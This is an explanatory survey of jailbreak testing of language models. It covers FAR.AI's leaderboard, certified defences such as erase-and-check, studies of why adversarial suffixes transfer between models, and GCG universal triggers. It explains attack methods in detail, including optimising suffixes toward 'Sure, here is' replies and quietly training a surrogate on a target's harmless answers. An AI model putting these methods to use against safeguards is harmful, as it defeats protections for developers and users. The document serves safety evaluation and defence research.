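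The human check could also miss errors. Reviewers took a second, blind look at the 84 answers on which the judge and the human had disagreed, and changed 18 of the human labels. The labels on the other 516 answers stayed the same. A second person labeled a fifth of the 600 answers, but FAR.AI used those labels only to measure how well reviewers agreed, not to correct the first ones. If the judge and the first reviewer made the same mistake on an answer, it stayed in the data as an agreement.

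### A floor, by FAR.AI's own account

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI says of the two clean results, "That is not a certificate of safety." Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard, which says developers should deploy safeguards that no known or easily found combination of these techniques reliably defeats. Timm and colleagues say that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but that one that fails it is guaranteed to have safeguards behind the state of the art. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the team left out adaptive attacks on purpose because it wanted a minimum that every deployed model ought to meet.

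The evidence supports this lopsided reading well. With a false alarm rate of 2.3%, a useless attack would be very unlikely to get through three rounds of testing and meet a 75% pass mark, so the 63 and 18 universal jailbreaks are almost certainly real. They are also embarrassing for the developers, because two competitors stopped the same attacks with publicly known defences. A model's failure on this test is enough to justify demanding repairs.

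A pass proves less, even about what happened during the test. An attack that worked on 40% of the requests in a domain would not add to the count of universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also sent each model the requests without a jailbreak, ten times each. By the judge's scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of the cyber requests at least once. Among 3,600 answers, that could well be a false positive. If it was real, repeating a request without a jailbreak was enough to get an answer from a model that had resisted 1,500 jailbreaks.

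### Mathematical guarantees

Testing can't establish that no attack works, but a proof can, provided someone first defines exactly what an attacker may do. Researchers developed such proofs for image classifiers, which attackers can fool with changes too small for people to notice.

The best-known method is *randomized smoothing*, from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Instead of classifying an image once, the system adds random noise to it many times, classifies every noisy copy and takes the most common answer. An attacker who shifts the image slightly also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old cloud and the new one overlap so much that the vote can't change by much. In the simplest form of the theorem, if a share $p_A>\tfrac12$ of the noisy copies get label A, then no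 shift shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the result. Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, the radius $R$ is about 1.16. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label for 49% of test images against every shift shorter than 0.5.

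In practice, the system has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample of noisy copies, using the same kind of bound as the rule of three, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Unlike a sample of attacks, these draws are independent and come from a known distribution, because the defender generates the noise. The theorem then extends the result from random noise to the worst shift any attacker could find within the radius. No such theorem exists for an attack suite, so even a thousand failed attacks put no limit on what the best attack can do.

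Text has no obvious equivalent of a small shift, so methods for language models restrict the attacker in other ways. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed *erase-and-check*, a defense against attacks that add a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a harmful request. In its simplest form, a safety filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system blocks the prompt.

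If an attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to the end of a request that the filter would flag by itself, then one of the shortened versions is the original request, which the filter flags. This holds even if the attacker has the filter's weights. A tester therefore only has to measure how often the filter catches requests with no added tokens, and the system's detection rate on requests with up to $d$ added tokens cannot be lower. In this narrow setting, a target-agnostic test can certify a minimum detection rate against every attack of this kind.

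The guarantee requires more computation when the attacker has more freedom. To cover adversarial endings of up to 20 tokens, the filter has to run 21 times. If the attacker can scatter 20 tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the filter has to check every version with up to 20 tokens erased, which is more than $10^{20}$ versions. False alarms also increase. For example, erasing the last two words of the harmless question "How do I make a bomb disposal robot?" leaves "How do I make a bomb?"

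These guarantees don't cover most jailbreaks, because most jailbreaks don't leave the request intact with a few tokens added. The reader in the earlier example who asked for a play about two librarians never asked who the murderer was, so erasing tokens can't recover that question. FAR.AI's invented technical book does contain a request, but hundreds of words may surround it. Translation and ciphers replace every token. Extending the proof to such cases would require a mathematical definition of "the same request in other words", which nobody has.

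*SmoothLLM* (2023), by Robey, Wong and colleagues, has the same limit. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and goes with the majority of the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters change. That is plausible for the gibberish strings that a computer search produces, but a role-play prompt can still work with a few typing errors.

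Finally, an erase-and-check guarantee covers how the filter classifies a prompt. If the filter fails to flag a harmful request even without adversarial text added, the guarantee doesn't apply to it, and the user gets whatever the model behind the filter generates.

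## Why an attack built on one model works on another

A target-agnostic suite can find a weakness only if attacks that work on other models also work on the target, which researchers call *transfer*. If every attack worked on every vulnerable model, one suite could test them all, and a clean record would be strong evidence of safety. A clean record would not be evidence of safety if attacks never transferred, because the suite would fail against every target. Real attacks transfer some of the time, and how well they transfer depends on the attack, the surrogate model and the target.

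### Image classifiers

Researchers first noticed transfer in programs that label images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. The changes were usually too small to see. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different number of layers, and even networks trained on entirely separate images. How often this happened depended on the pair of networks. On handwritten digits, the second network mislabeled between 2% and 87% of the altered images.

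Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that an attack built on one kind of model could work on another. When they altered images of digits to fool a logistic regression model, a support vector machine misclassified 91% of them and a decision tree misclassified 87%. They also attacked image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96% and 89% of the altered images. Those two attacks weren't target-agnostic, because Papernot and colleagues first sent each service 800 queries and trained a surrogate on its answers.

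*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that attacks transfer because networks respond largely linearly to their inputs, which lets many tiny changes add up to a large one. Later theories put more weight on the data. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) worked out conditions on the data under which attacks transfer between simple linear and quadratic models. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that different models learn similar fragile features, as Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) recount in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*.

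A fragile feature is a pattern that helps predict the right label but that a tiny change can reverse. Suppose a faint texture is more common in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs. Training for accuracy rewards relying on the texture, so two classifiers trained separately will probably both rely on it, and an attacker who alters the texture fools both. Language models might share weaknesses for the same reason, since they learn from much of the same text and developers train them to refuse similar requests.

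### Attacks on text and attacks on internal signals

Two models can behave identically and still work differently inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use this fact to explain why some attacks transfer and others don't. Let a model turn an input $x$ into a list of internal numbers $\phi(x)$, its *representation*, and then into an output $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. Now build a second model that scrambles the representation with an invertible matrix $Q$ and unscrambles it at the last step:

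$$\tilde f(x)=(Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x))=w\cdot\phi(x)=f(x).$$

An attack that changes the input has the same effect on both models, because they give the same output for every input. An attack that adds $\delta$ directly to the representation changes the first model's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$, which is usually a different number. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best such attack on the first model keeps on average only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of its effect on the second. For $H=4{,}096$, which is common in 8-billion-parameter models, that is about 1%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction.

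The experimental results mostly match the algebra. Gupta and colleagues tuned "soft prompts", which are strings of numbers fed into a language model in place of words. These attacks worked on the model they were tuned on but mostly failed on independently developed models. They did transfer among 13 versions of a single Llama model, which differed only in some extra training and had nearly the same representations.

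Jailbreak suites consist mainly of text, so their attacks can transfer, but they may not. Gupta and colleagues also took 16 models that accept both images and text, tuned text suffixes on two at a time, and tried them on the other 14. The success rate of a single attack ranged from 0% to 100% across those 14.

Two earlier studies found that images tuned pixel by pixel to jailbreak models that accept images hardly transfer at all. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because each model's adapter converts images into internal signals in its own way, so a tuned image acts like an attack on the representation. If a tester tunes images on one model and they all fail on another, the tester has learned very little about the second model.

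### Strong attacks and similar models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied what predicts whether jailbreaks transfer between language models. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each answer from 0 (harmless or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful).

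The *strength* of a prompt $\tilde p$ on a model is its average score, and its *success* is its best score:

$$\mu(\tilde p)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}s_j,\qquad \delta(\tilde p)=\max_j s_j.$$

The ten answers matter because scores vary so much. For nearly one prompt in five, the same model gave both an answer that scored 0 and an answer that scored 1.

To measure the similarity of two models, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that the first model represents most similarly, and then did the same for the second model. If $G$ and $G'$ are the two resulting sets of neighbouring pairs, the similarity is

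$$\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}.$$

A value of 1 means that the models share every neighbour. If they share 50 of every 100 neighbours, the value is one third. Applying a rotation to one model, as in the algebra above, wouldn't change the value, because the measure depends only on which prompts are close together.

Angell and colleagues then checked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another, for all 380 ordered pairs of models. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so low similarity doesn't rule it out. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

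Their measure of transfer is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that breaks the target was stronger on the source model than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts break the target, and they are the ten that were strongest on the source, the AUROC is a perfect 1 even though the attack success rate is about 0.1%. The result therefore shows that the same prompts tend to be the most dangerous for similar models, but not how many of those prompts will work.

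Similar models tend to come from the same family and share training data, and the shared data could be the real cause of transfer. To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues changed it by training a "student" model from one family to imitate a "teacher" from another. They used the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and never gave the teacher a harmful request. They also trained the student on 5,120 of its own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse.

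They did this with three pairs of models. In the pair that changed most, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. In all three pairs, prompts that were strong on the student became more likely to work on the teacher. Suffixes tuned on the student after its training also transferred better than those tuned on the original student.

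That is fairly good evidence that similarity causes transfer, though it comes from only three pairs. A student trained on an unrelated model's harmless answers would have been a useful control, because any extra training changes which prompts count as strong on the student.

The method would help a tester who wants a better surrogate, but a suite tuned on such a student is no longer target-agnostic. It draws on the target's answers, as Papernot and colleagues' attacks on Amazon and Google did, even though those answers are harmless. Their harmlessness makes the preparation hard for a developer to spot, since nobody sends the model anything suspicious until the finished attack arrives.

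### What a transferable suffix does inside a model

Ball and colleagues looked inside models to see what distinguishes the suffixes that transfer. They relied on an earlier discovery, the *refusal direction*. When a model processes a prompt, its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers. Subtracting the average list for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction in the space of internal states. Adding this direction to the model's state makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

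The team used the GCG search to produce 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, on each of four small open models. They tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. For each combination, they measured how strongly the bare request points along the refusal direction, how far the suffix pushes the model back along that direction, and how far it moves the model perpendicular to that direction. They also measured how similar in meaning the new request was to the suffix's original request.

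The backward push was the best overall predictor of success. When Ball and colleagues considered it alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 4 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one predicted very little, so a suffix tuned on a request about fraud may work just as well on one about explosives. Some suffixes failed on the request they were tuned on but worked on others.

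Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues analysed transfer between models for only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes from Llama, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. The push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but so few suffixes worked in the other direction that no factor was statistically significant. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair of models, which would hide a difference like this.

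Ball and colleagues also tried to use their findings to improve attacks. When they changed the GCG search to reward a bigger push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but too large a reward made the attack worse than before. Rewarding sideways movement raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7%, in a much smaller test. These gains suggest that the push is part of the cause, but most of what makes a suffix work on a well-defended model remains unexplained. An outside tester couldn't measure the push on a closed model, because that requires the model's internal states.

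### Why transfer fails

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks fail to transfer because they fit the model they were built on too closely. They estimate how much each part of a prompt affects a model's interpretation of its intent by removing that part and measuring how the model's prediction changes. In their main example, a GCG suffix tuned on Llama-2-7B-Chat accounted for 63% of the total effect on that model, leaving the harmful words with very little influence. On the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, the suffix accounted for only 35%, the harmful words regained influence, and the model refused. Even on the 7B model, swapping the suffix's two halves cut its share from 63% to 40%.

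Lin and colleagues tried GCG suffixes built on Llama-2-7B-Chat on several other models. The success rate was 1.4% on Llama-2-13B-Chat and 1.7% on Llama 3.1 8B, but 92% on Vicuna 13B and 96% on Mixtral. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so these rates are probably too high. By that measure, the jailbreak method PAIR succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-4, but the answers averaged only 2.2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. But the gap between 1.4% and 96% is far too large to be a result of how they counted successes.

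Overfitting can't be the whole explanation either, because a suffix that worked only with one model's exact parameters would not succeed 92% of the time on Vicuna. Similarity between models doesn't explain the pattern on its own, since a larger model from the surrogate's family resisted the attack while models from other developers did not. It seems more likely that a suffix becomes less effective on any new model, but remains effective enough to break a weakly defended model, though not a well-defended one. The lopsided transfer between Llama and Qwen fits this explanation, as does HarmBench's finding that a smaller Vicuna model complied with almost a quarter of harmful requests without any attack.

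If that is right, testers should prefer surrogates that are hard to break and similar to the target. They should also expect the highest transfer rates on the models that least need testing.

### Two models from the same recipe

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested a surrogate about as similar to the target as possible without being a copy. It was trained on the same data in the same way, but from a different random seed, which sets the model's initial weights and the order in which it processes its training data.

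Chang and colleagues trained three one-billion-parameter models on each of 25 collections of text, varying only the random seed. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and they measured how often each prompt got past the model's refusals. For every pair of models, they calculated the correlation between these rates across prompts, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

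| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | A prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one also does on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Starting a new run causes most of the drop, and also changing the data adds little. Even repeating a run with the same seed on different hardware produced models with a correlation of only 0.844. Tiny differences in computation seem to be enough to give each run its own weaknesses. These weaknesses are so distinctive that 50 random prompts were enough to tell, with 98% accuracy, which of the 75 runs a model came from.

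Attacks transfer more reliably as a suite than individually. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of the prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from a separate training run on the same data. They worked 93% as often, and 92% as often when the data differed too. But the single best attack template out of 91 remained the best in only 27% of pairs of models from separate runs. A tester with hundreds of varied, strong attacks can therefore expect most of their effectiveness to carry over, but relying on a single favourite is risky.

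The study also helps in judging suites tuned on a target's earlier versions. If version 2 is version 1 with further training, it comes from the same pretraining run and probably shares many of version 1's weaknesses. If the developer started a new pretraining run, the old suite may be much less informative, even if the product has the same name. Outsiders often can't tell which happened.

These results come from models that were far smaller than any leading system and easy to break. After correcting for the judge's errors, Chang and colleagues estimate that about 28% of answers to the jailbreak prompts were not refusals. Nearly all the models also had the same safety training, which models from rival companies do not share. The correlations between rival companies' models could be considerably lower.

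### When nothing transfers

Suppose a tester runs a suite of transferred attacks on a new model and every one fails. It is tempting to conclude that the model is safe, but there are at least three explanations:

- The target is robust, and would also resist attacks made specifically for it.
- The surrogate was too unlike the target, so attacks that exploit the surrogate's weaknesses miss the target's.
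- The developer has patched these particular attacks, by training against them or filtering them, and left the underlying weakness in place.

Some filters would make the third explanation especially likely. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending each prompt to a very small language model first and blocking the prompt if too many of the small model's draft answers are unsafe. The filter works because jailbreaks transfer from large models to small ones, though how well they transfer varies with the model and the attack. It should therefore be best at stopping attacks that transfer widely, which are the ones a target-agnostic suite contains. An attack that works only on the large model behind the filter would be more likely to get through.

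Bayes' rule shows how much a clean record should change a tester's mind. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the test, that the target is vulnerable. Let $d$ be the suite's *detection rate*, meaning the probability that at least one attack would succeed if the target were vulnerable. Assume that the judge never reports a false success on a secure model. Then

$$P(\text{vulnerable}\mid\text{no successes})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)}.$$

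Start with even odds, $\pi=0.5$. If the suite would expose a vulnerable model 40% of the time, the probability that the target is vulnerable after a clean record is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.6}{0.5\times0.6+0.5}=37.5\%.$$

If the suite would expose a vulnerable model 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 5%. Both testers would report zero successes, but one would have good evidence of safety and the other very little.

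The starting probability matters just as much:

| Probability of vulnerability before the test | After a clean record, if $d=40\%$ | After a clean record, if $d=95\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 84% | 31% |
| 99% | 98% | 83% |

If "vulnerable" means that some attack would work, a starting probability of 50% is too low. The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it tried, so 99% would be more realistic, and the tester would still be fairly sure that the model can be broken even if an excellent suite found nothing. A clean record is more useful for a narrower claim, such as that no attacker with one day and only public tools would succeed. The tester has to choose the claim first, because both $\pi$ and $d$ depend on it.

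If a suite of attacks fails, a second suite of the same kind is less likely to expose a vulnerable target than the first was. Suppose, for illustration, that a target has a 50% chance of being vulnerable, and that a vulnerable target is equally likely to be one of three types. The suite exposes 95% of those that resemble the surrogate, 40% of those unlike it, and 10% of those whose developers have patched the known attacks. On average it exposes 48% of vulnerable targets, so if it finds nothing, the probability that the target is vulnerable falls from 50% to 34%. But if the target is vulnerable, there is now a 58% chance that it is a patched model and only a 3% chance that it resembles the surrogate. A second such suite would therefore have only a 24% chance of exposing it. The tester would do better to change the surrogate or the type of attack.

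### Estimating the detection rate

Published transfer rates don't supply $d$. In the survey *SoK*, for instance, the attack that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average. It could succeed on 43% of tries against every model, in which case ten independent tries would expose a vulnerable model 99.6% of the time. Or it could always work on 43% of models and never on the rest, in which case repeated tries would still expose only 43% of models. The success rates of Gupta and colleagues' suffixes ranged from 0% to 100% across models, which suggests that the second case is sometimes closer to the truth.

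A tester can estimate $d$ directly by collecting models that someone has already broken by other means and counting how many the suite also exposes. The collection has to exclude the surrogates and any model used to select the attacks. Even if the suite exposed every model in the collection, the tester would need 59 models to be 95% confident that $d$ is at least 95%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Those 59 would have to be independent, but most open models are related to a few popular ones. Thirteen versions of one Llama model, like those in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, would provide little more evidence than one.

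A bigger problem is that a new model isn't a random draw from the collection. Models that somebody has already broken are mostly older and weaker, and their developers had less time to train against public attacks. A suite that breaks all of them may still miss the weaknesses of a model built after the suite came out.

One partial remedy is to rely mainly on the models that most resemble the target. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) describe a way to find these models without access to a model's internals. They send the same questions to many models, convert the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and place models with similar answers close together on a map. They then predict a new model's attack success rate from the rates of its neighbours.

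Helm and colleagues, using 79 models, combined this prediction with the new model's own results on a small sample of attack prompts. With 50 prompts instead of 2,622, they picked out the most easily broken quarter of models with high accuracy (0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect). A map built from harmless questions was about as useful as one built from harmful questions. A tester could therefore use harmless questions to check how close the target is to the surrogates and report that with the result. The suite would remain target-agnostic as long as nobody used the answers to choose or change the attacks.

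However, the method predicts a model's score on a particular suite. If the suite misses a weakness, the predicted score won't reflect it. To estimate a detection rate, a tester would have to replace those scores with a record of which neighbouring models passed the suite but had other attacks later succeed against them.

Claude Fable 5 passed FAR.AI's test but may still be vulnerable, depending on the definition. If "vulnerable" means breakable by sustained automated attacks like those in Franco's study, the test missed a vulnerable model. If it means having a universal jailbreak among the combinations of FAR.AI's 67 techniques, nobody knows whether the model is vulnerable.

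## Universal triggers and what they are universal across

A suite needs many attacks because each one works only on some requests and some models. One string that worked everywhere could replace the whole suite, and several papers have announced "universal" attacks. They don't all mean the same thing by the word. A string can be universal

- *across inputs*, if adding it to almost any ordinary text, such as a film review, makes a model give the wrong output;
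- *across requests*, if adding it to almost any harmful request gets a model to comply;
- *across models*, if it works on models that nobody used to build it.

A string that is universal across inputs works on every text or request given to one model. A string that is universal across models works on at least some inputs to every model. A string that works on every input to one model may still fail on every input to another.

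Researchers often call such a string a *trigger*. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, built one that made a question-answering program give the same wrong name in reply to 48.3% of "who" questions. It worked only 4.2% of the time on another version of the program that represented words differently. Success also varies between models when the trigger is meant to make them comply with harmful requests. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tuned one suffix on four small open models. It got GPT-3.5 to comply with 47.4% of 388 harmful requests, but Claude 2 with only 1.8%.

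### From images to text

The idea began with images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one faint pattern that would make an image classifier change its label for almost any photograph. If $k(x)$ is the label for photograph $x$, they wanted a pattern $v$, below a fixed size, such that

$$\Pr_{x}\big[k(x+v)\neq k(x)\big]\ge 1-\delta,$$

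where $\delta$ is the share of photographs on which the pattern may fail. Their program goes through a set of photographs one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change a label, the program finds the smallest addition that would change it, adds this to the pattern, and shrinks the result if it has grown too large. They built patterns for six networks from 10,000 photographs, and each pattern changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new ones.

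The patterns changed fewer labels on networks they weren't built on. One built on GoogLeNet changed 79% of that network's labels but only 39% to 46% on the other five. The most transferable pattern, built on VGG-19, changed at least 53% on every network. Because the patterns partly transferred, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called them "doubly universal", though only "to some extent". A later survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), explains that "universal" originally referred to images, not models.

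Nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, so Wallace and colleagues needed a different search for text. They wanted a trigger $t$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde y,\,f(t;x))\big].$$

Here $f(t;x)$ is the model's output when the trigger $t$ comes before input $x$, $\tilde y$ is the output the attacker wants, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model gives that output. The search starts from a meaningless trigger such as "the the the". At each step it takes a batch of inputs, calculates how the loss would respond to small changes in the numbers that represent each trigger word, and uses the result to roughly rank replacement words. It then tries the best candidates, keeps those that lower the loss most, and repeats.

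Three unrelated words, placed before positive film reviews, cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another test used three models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, adding the single word "nobody" to it cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1% on all three models, including one that was not used to find the word.

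Shared training data is a good explanation for the transfer in that case. All three models learned from the same sentence pairs, in which "nobody" was a strong sign of contradiction, so they learned the same shortcut. Wallace and colleagues found no such simple explanation for their question-answering triggers, which transferred erratically. The trigger for "why" questions worked 31.6% of the time on the model it was built for and 49.7% on the version where the "who" trigger almost always failed. The researchers raised the latter rate to 72.9% by deleting words from the "why" trigger, but they queried that version to do it, so the shortened trigger was no longer target-agnostic.

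### GCG and the closed models of 2023

Zou and colleagues adapted this search to models with safety training, and the result was GCG, the suffix method that HarmBench later included. Instead of a wrong label, GCG aims for an answer that begins by agreeing, with words such as "Sure, here is". A model that has started an answer this way will usually continue it. Let $y_i$ be the agreeing opening for harmful request $x_i$, and $p_m$ the probability that model $m$ assigns to it. The search looks for one suffix $s$ that minimises

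$$\sum_{m}\sum_{i}-\log p_m\big(y_i \mid x_i, s\big).$$

The sum over $i$ favours suffixes that work on many requests, and the sum over $m$ favours suffixes that work on many models. An attacker can leave out either sum. Using 25 requests and one model at a time, Zou and colleagues found a suffix that worked on 98 of 100 new requests to Vicuna 7B and another that worked on 84 of 100 to Llama 2 7B Chat. Both suffixes were universal across requests, though neither result involved a second model.

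To test transfer, "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" tuned two suffixes on two Vicuna models and a third on those two plus two Guanaco models. It also joined the three into one long suffix, then tried the suffixes on closed models with 388 new requests. The companies have long since replaced those closed models, so the success rates are of historical interest only.

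| What they sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Success with any of the four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The most striking numbers are in the last row, which measures a small suite of suffixes rather than a single universal string. No single suffix worked on more than 36.1% of requests to PaLM 2, but at least one of them worked on 66%. Each prompt was also scored on eight randomly sampled PaLM 2 answers, and one harmful answer was enough to count as a success. The Vicuna row is slightly inflated too, because it reports the better of two suffixes for each target, and choosing between them requires that target's answers.

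GPT-3.5 may have been unusually vulnerable to suffixes found using Vicuna, which had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Zou and colleagues point out that this could explain why the suffixes worked so much better on OpenAI's models than on Claude. Angell and colleagues later made this explanation more plausible by showing that training one model to imitate another's harmless answers made attacks transfer from the first to the second. Zou and colleagues also found that success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, while the loss on the four open models stayed low.

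### A test on 13 open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, checked how dependable this transfer was. They used GCG to build triggers on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, three triggers for each combination, and tried them on 13 open models. Their measure was the rise in the attack success rate,

$$\Delta\text{ASR}=\text{ASR with the trigger}-\text{ASR without it},$$

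with negative values counted as zero. This avoids crediting a trigger with requests that the model would have answered anyway.

Some triggers worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco 7B, but the average rise was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and one version of Starling 7B. These three and three others from the same families were the six most resistant models. Their developers had all used *preference optimisation*, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The remaining seven models had mainly learned by *fine-tuning* on example answers, which teaches a model to imitate them.

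Building triggers directly on the six preference-optimised models didn't help much. The triggers didn't transfer consistently to other models, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Many also failed on the models they were built for. Triggers built on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points.

Meade and colleagues then fine-tuned some models themselves. They trained one of them, starting from the base version of Llama 2 7B, to imitate the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat. Without an attack, it gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests on average across five test sets, compared with 1.0% for one of the preference-optimised Starling models. But GCG jailbroke it within a few steps. It had learned to refuse like Llama 2 7B Chat without gaining that model's resistance to attack, and a tester who sent the two models only bare requests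 would have missed this difference.

Triggers built on fine-tuned models were also universal across requests. Meade and colleagues built them with 25 requests and then tried them on new ones, including requests for hate speech, a subject the original 25 didn't cover. The triggers worked about as well on most of the new test sets as on the old one. The same kind of trigger had almost no effect on Llama 2 Chat.

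The type of training may not explain the whole gap. In the tests, Llama 2 and Starling each ran with a standing instruction to avoid harmful content, while Vicuna and Guanaco had only a general instruction to be helpful and polite. That difference probably helped Llama 2 and Starling, but it can't have been decisive, because Gemma resisted without a standing instruction and the imitation model broke despite being trained with the same instruction as Llama 2. The models probably also differed in the amount of safety training, as well as the method. GPT-3.5 doesn't fit a simple rule, since OpenAI trained it with preference optimisation and Zou and colleagues' suffixes still broke it often.

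### How far the two studies disagree

Meade and colleagues say their results don't contradict the earlier ones. They reproduced several of the earlier results, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The two studies differed in almost every choice that affects a success rate.

| | Zou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models attacked | Open models such as Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 7B Chat, and five closed models | 13 open models, six of them preference-optimised |
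| Requests | 388 that the search had not used | In the main test, the 25 that the search had used |
| Judge | Looks for stock refusal phrases | Llama Guard, a model that labels answers as harmful or harmless |
| Main score for transfer | Best suffix, or any of four | Average of three triggers, minus the rate without a trigger |

Phrase-matching probably raised Zou and colleagues' rates. The choice of requests favored Meade and colleagues' triggers, which were tested on requests they had been built on, but those triggers still failed.

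The difference between the best and the average trigger probably matters most. If three triggers succeed on 60%, 0% and 0% of requests, the best scores 60% but the average is 20%. GCG's actual results vary this much. When Meade and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama 2 7B Chat with the phrase-matching judge, their best trigger worked on 59.7% of new requests, compared with the 84% that Zou and colleagues had reported. The average over three triggers was 38%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points.

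An attacker cares about the best trigger, since one is enough. Zou and colleagues showed that widely transferable suffixes existed in 2023. Meade and colleagues showed that someone running the same search shouldn't expect to find one, though they explicitly leave open whether some trigger could transfer to preference-optimised models. Meade and colleagues' finding matters more to a tester with a few transferred suffixes and a new model, because it concerns how often such suffixes work.

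### What has carried over since

Universality across requests has been strong on small open models. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) took GCG suffixes that had each been built for a single request to Mistral 7B and added them to unrelated requests, where they worked 51.3% of the time. The success rate depended little on which request a suffix came from or how well the search had optimised it. This fits Ball and colleagues' finding that the best suffixes push a model away from refusal in general.

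Transfer between models was weaker and depended on the requests. Suffixes from other models succeeded on Mistral 7B 36% of the time with one set of requests, but 11.8% of the time with HarmBench requests and fewer source models. Wertheizer and colleagues also found that more similar pairs of models tended to share more attacks when both came from the same family (a rank correlation of 0.91), but fewer when they came from different families (−0.34).

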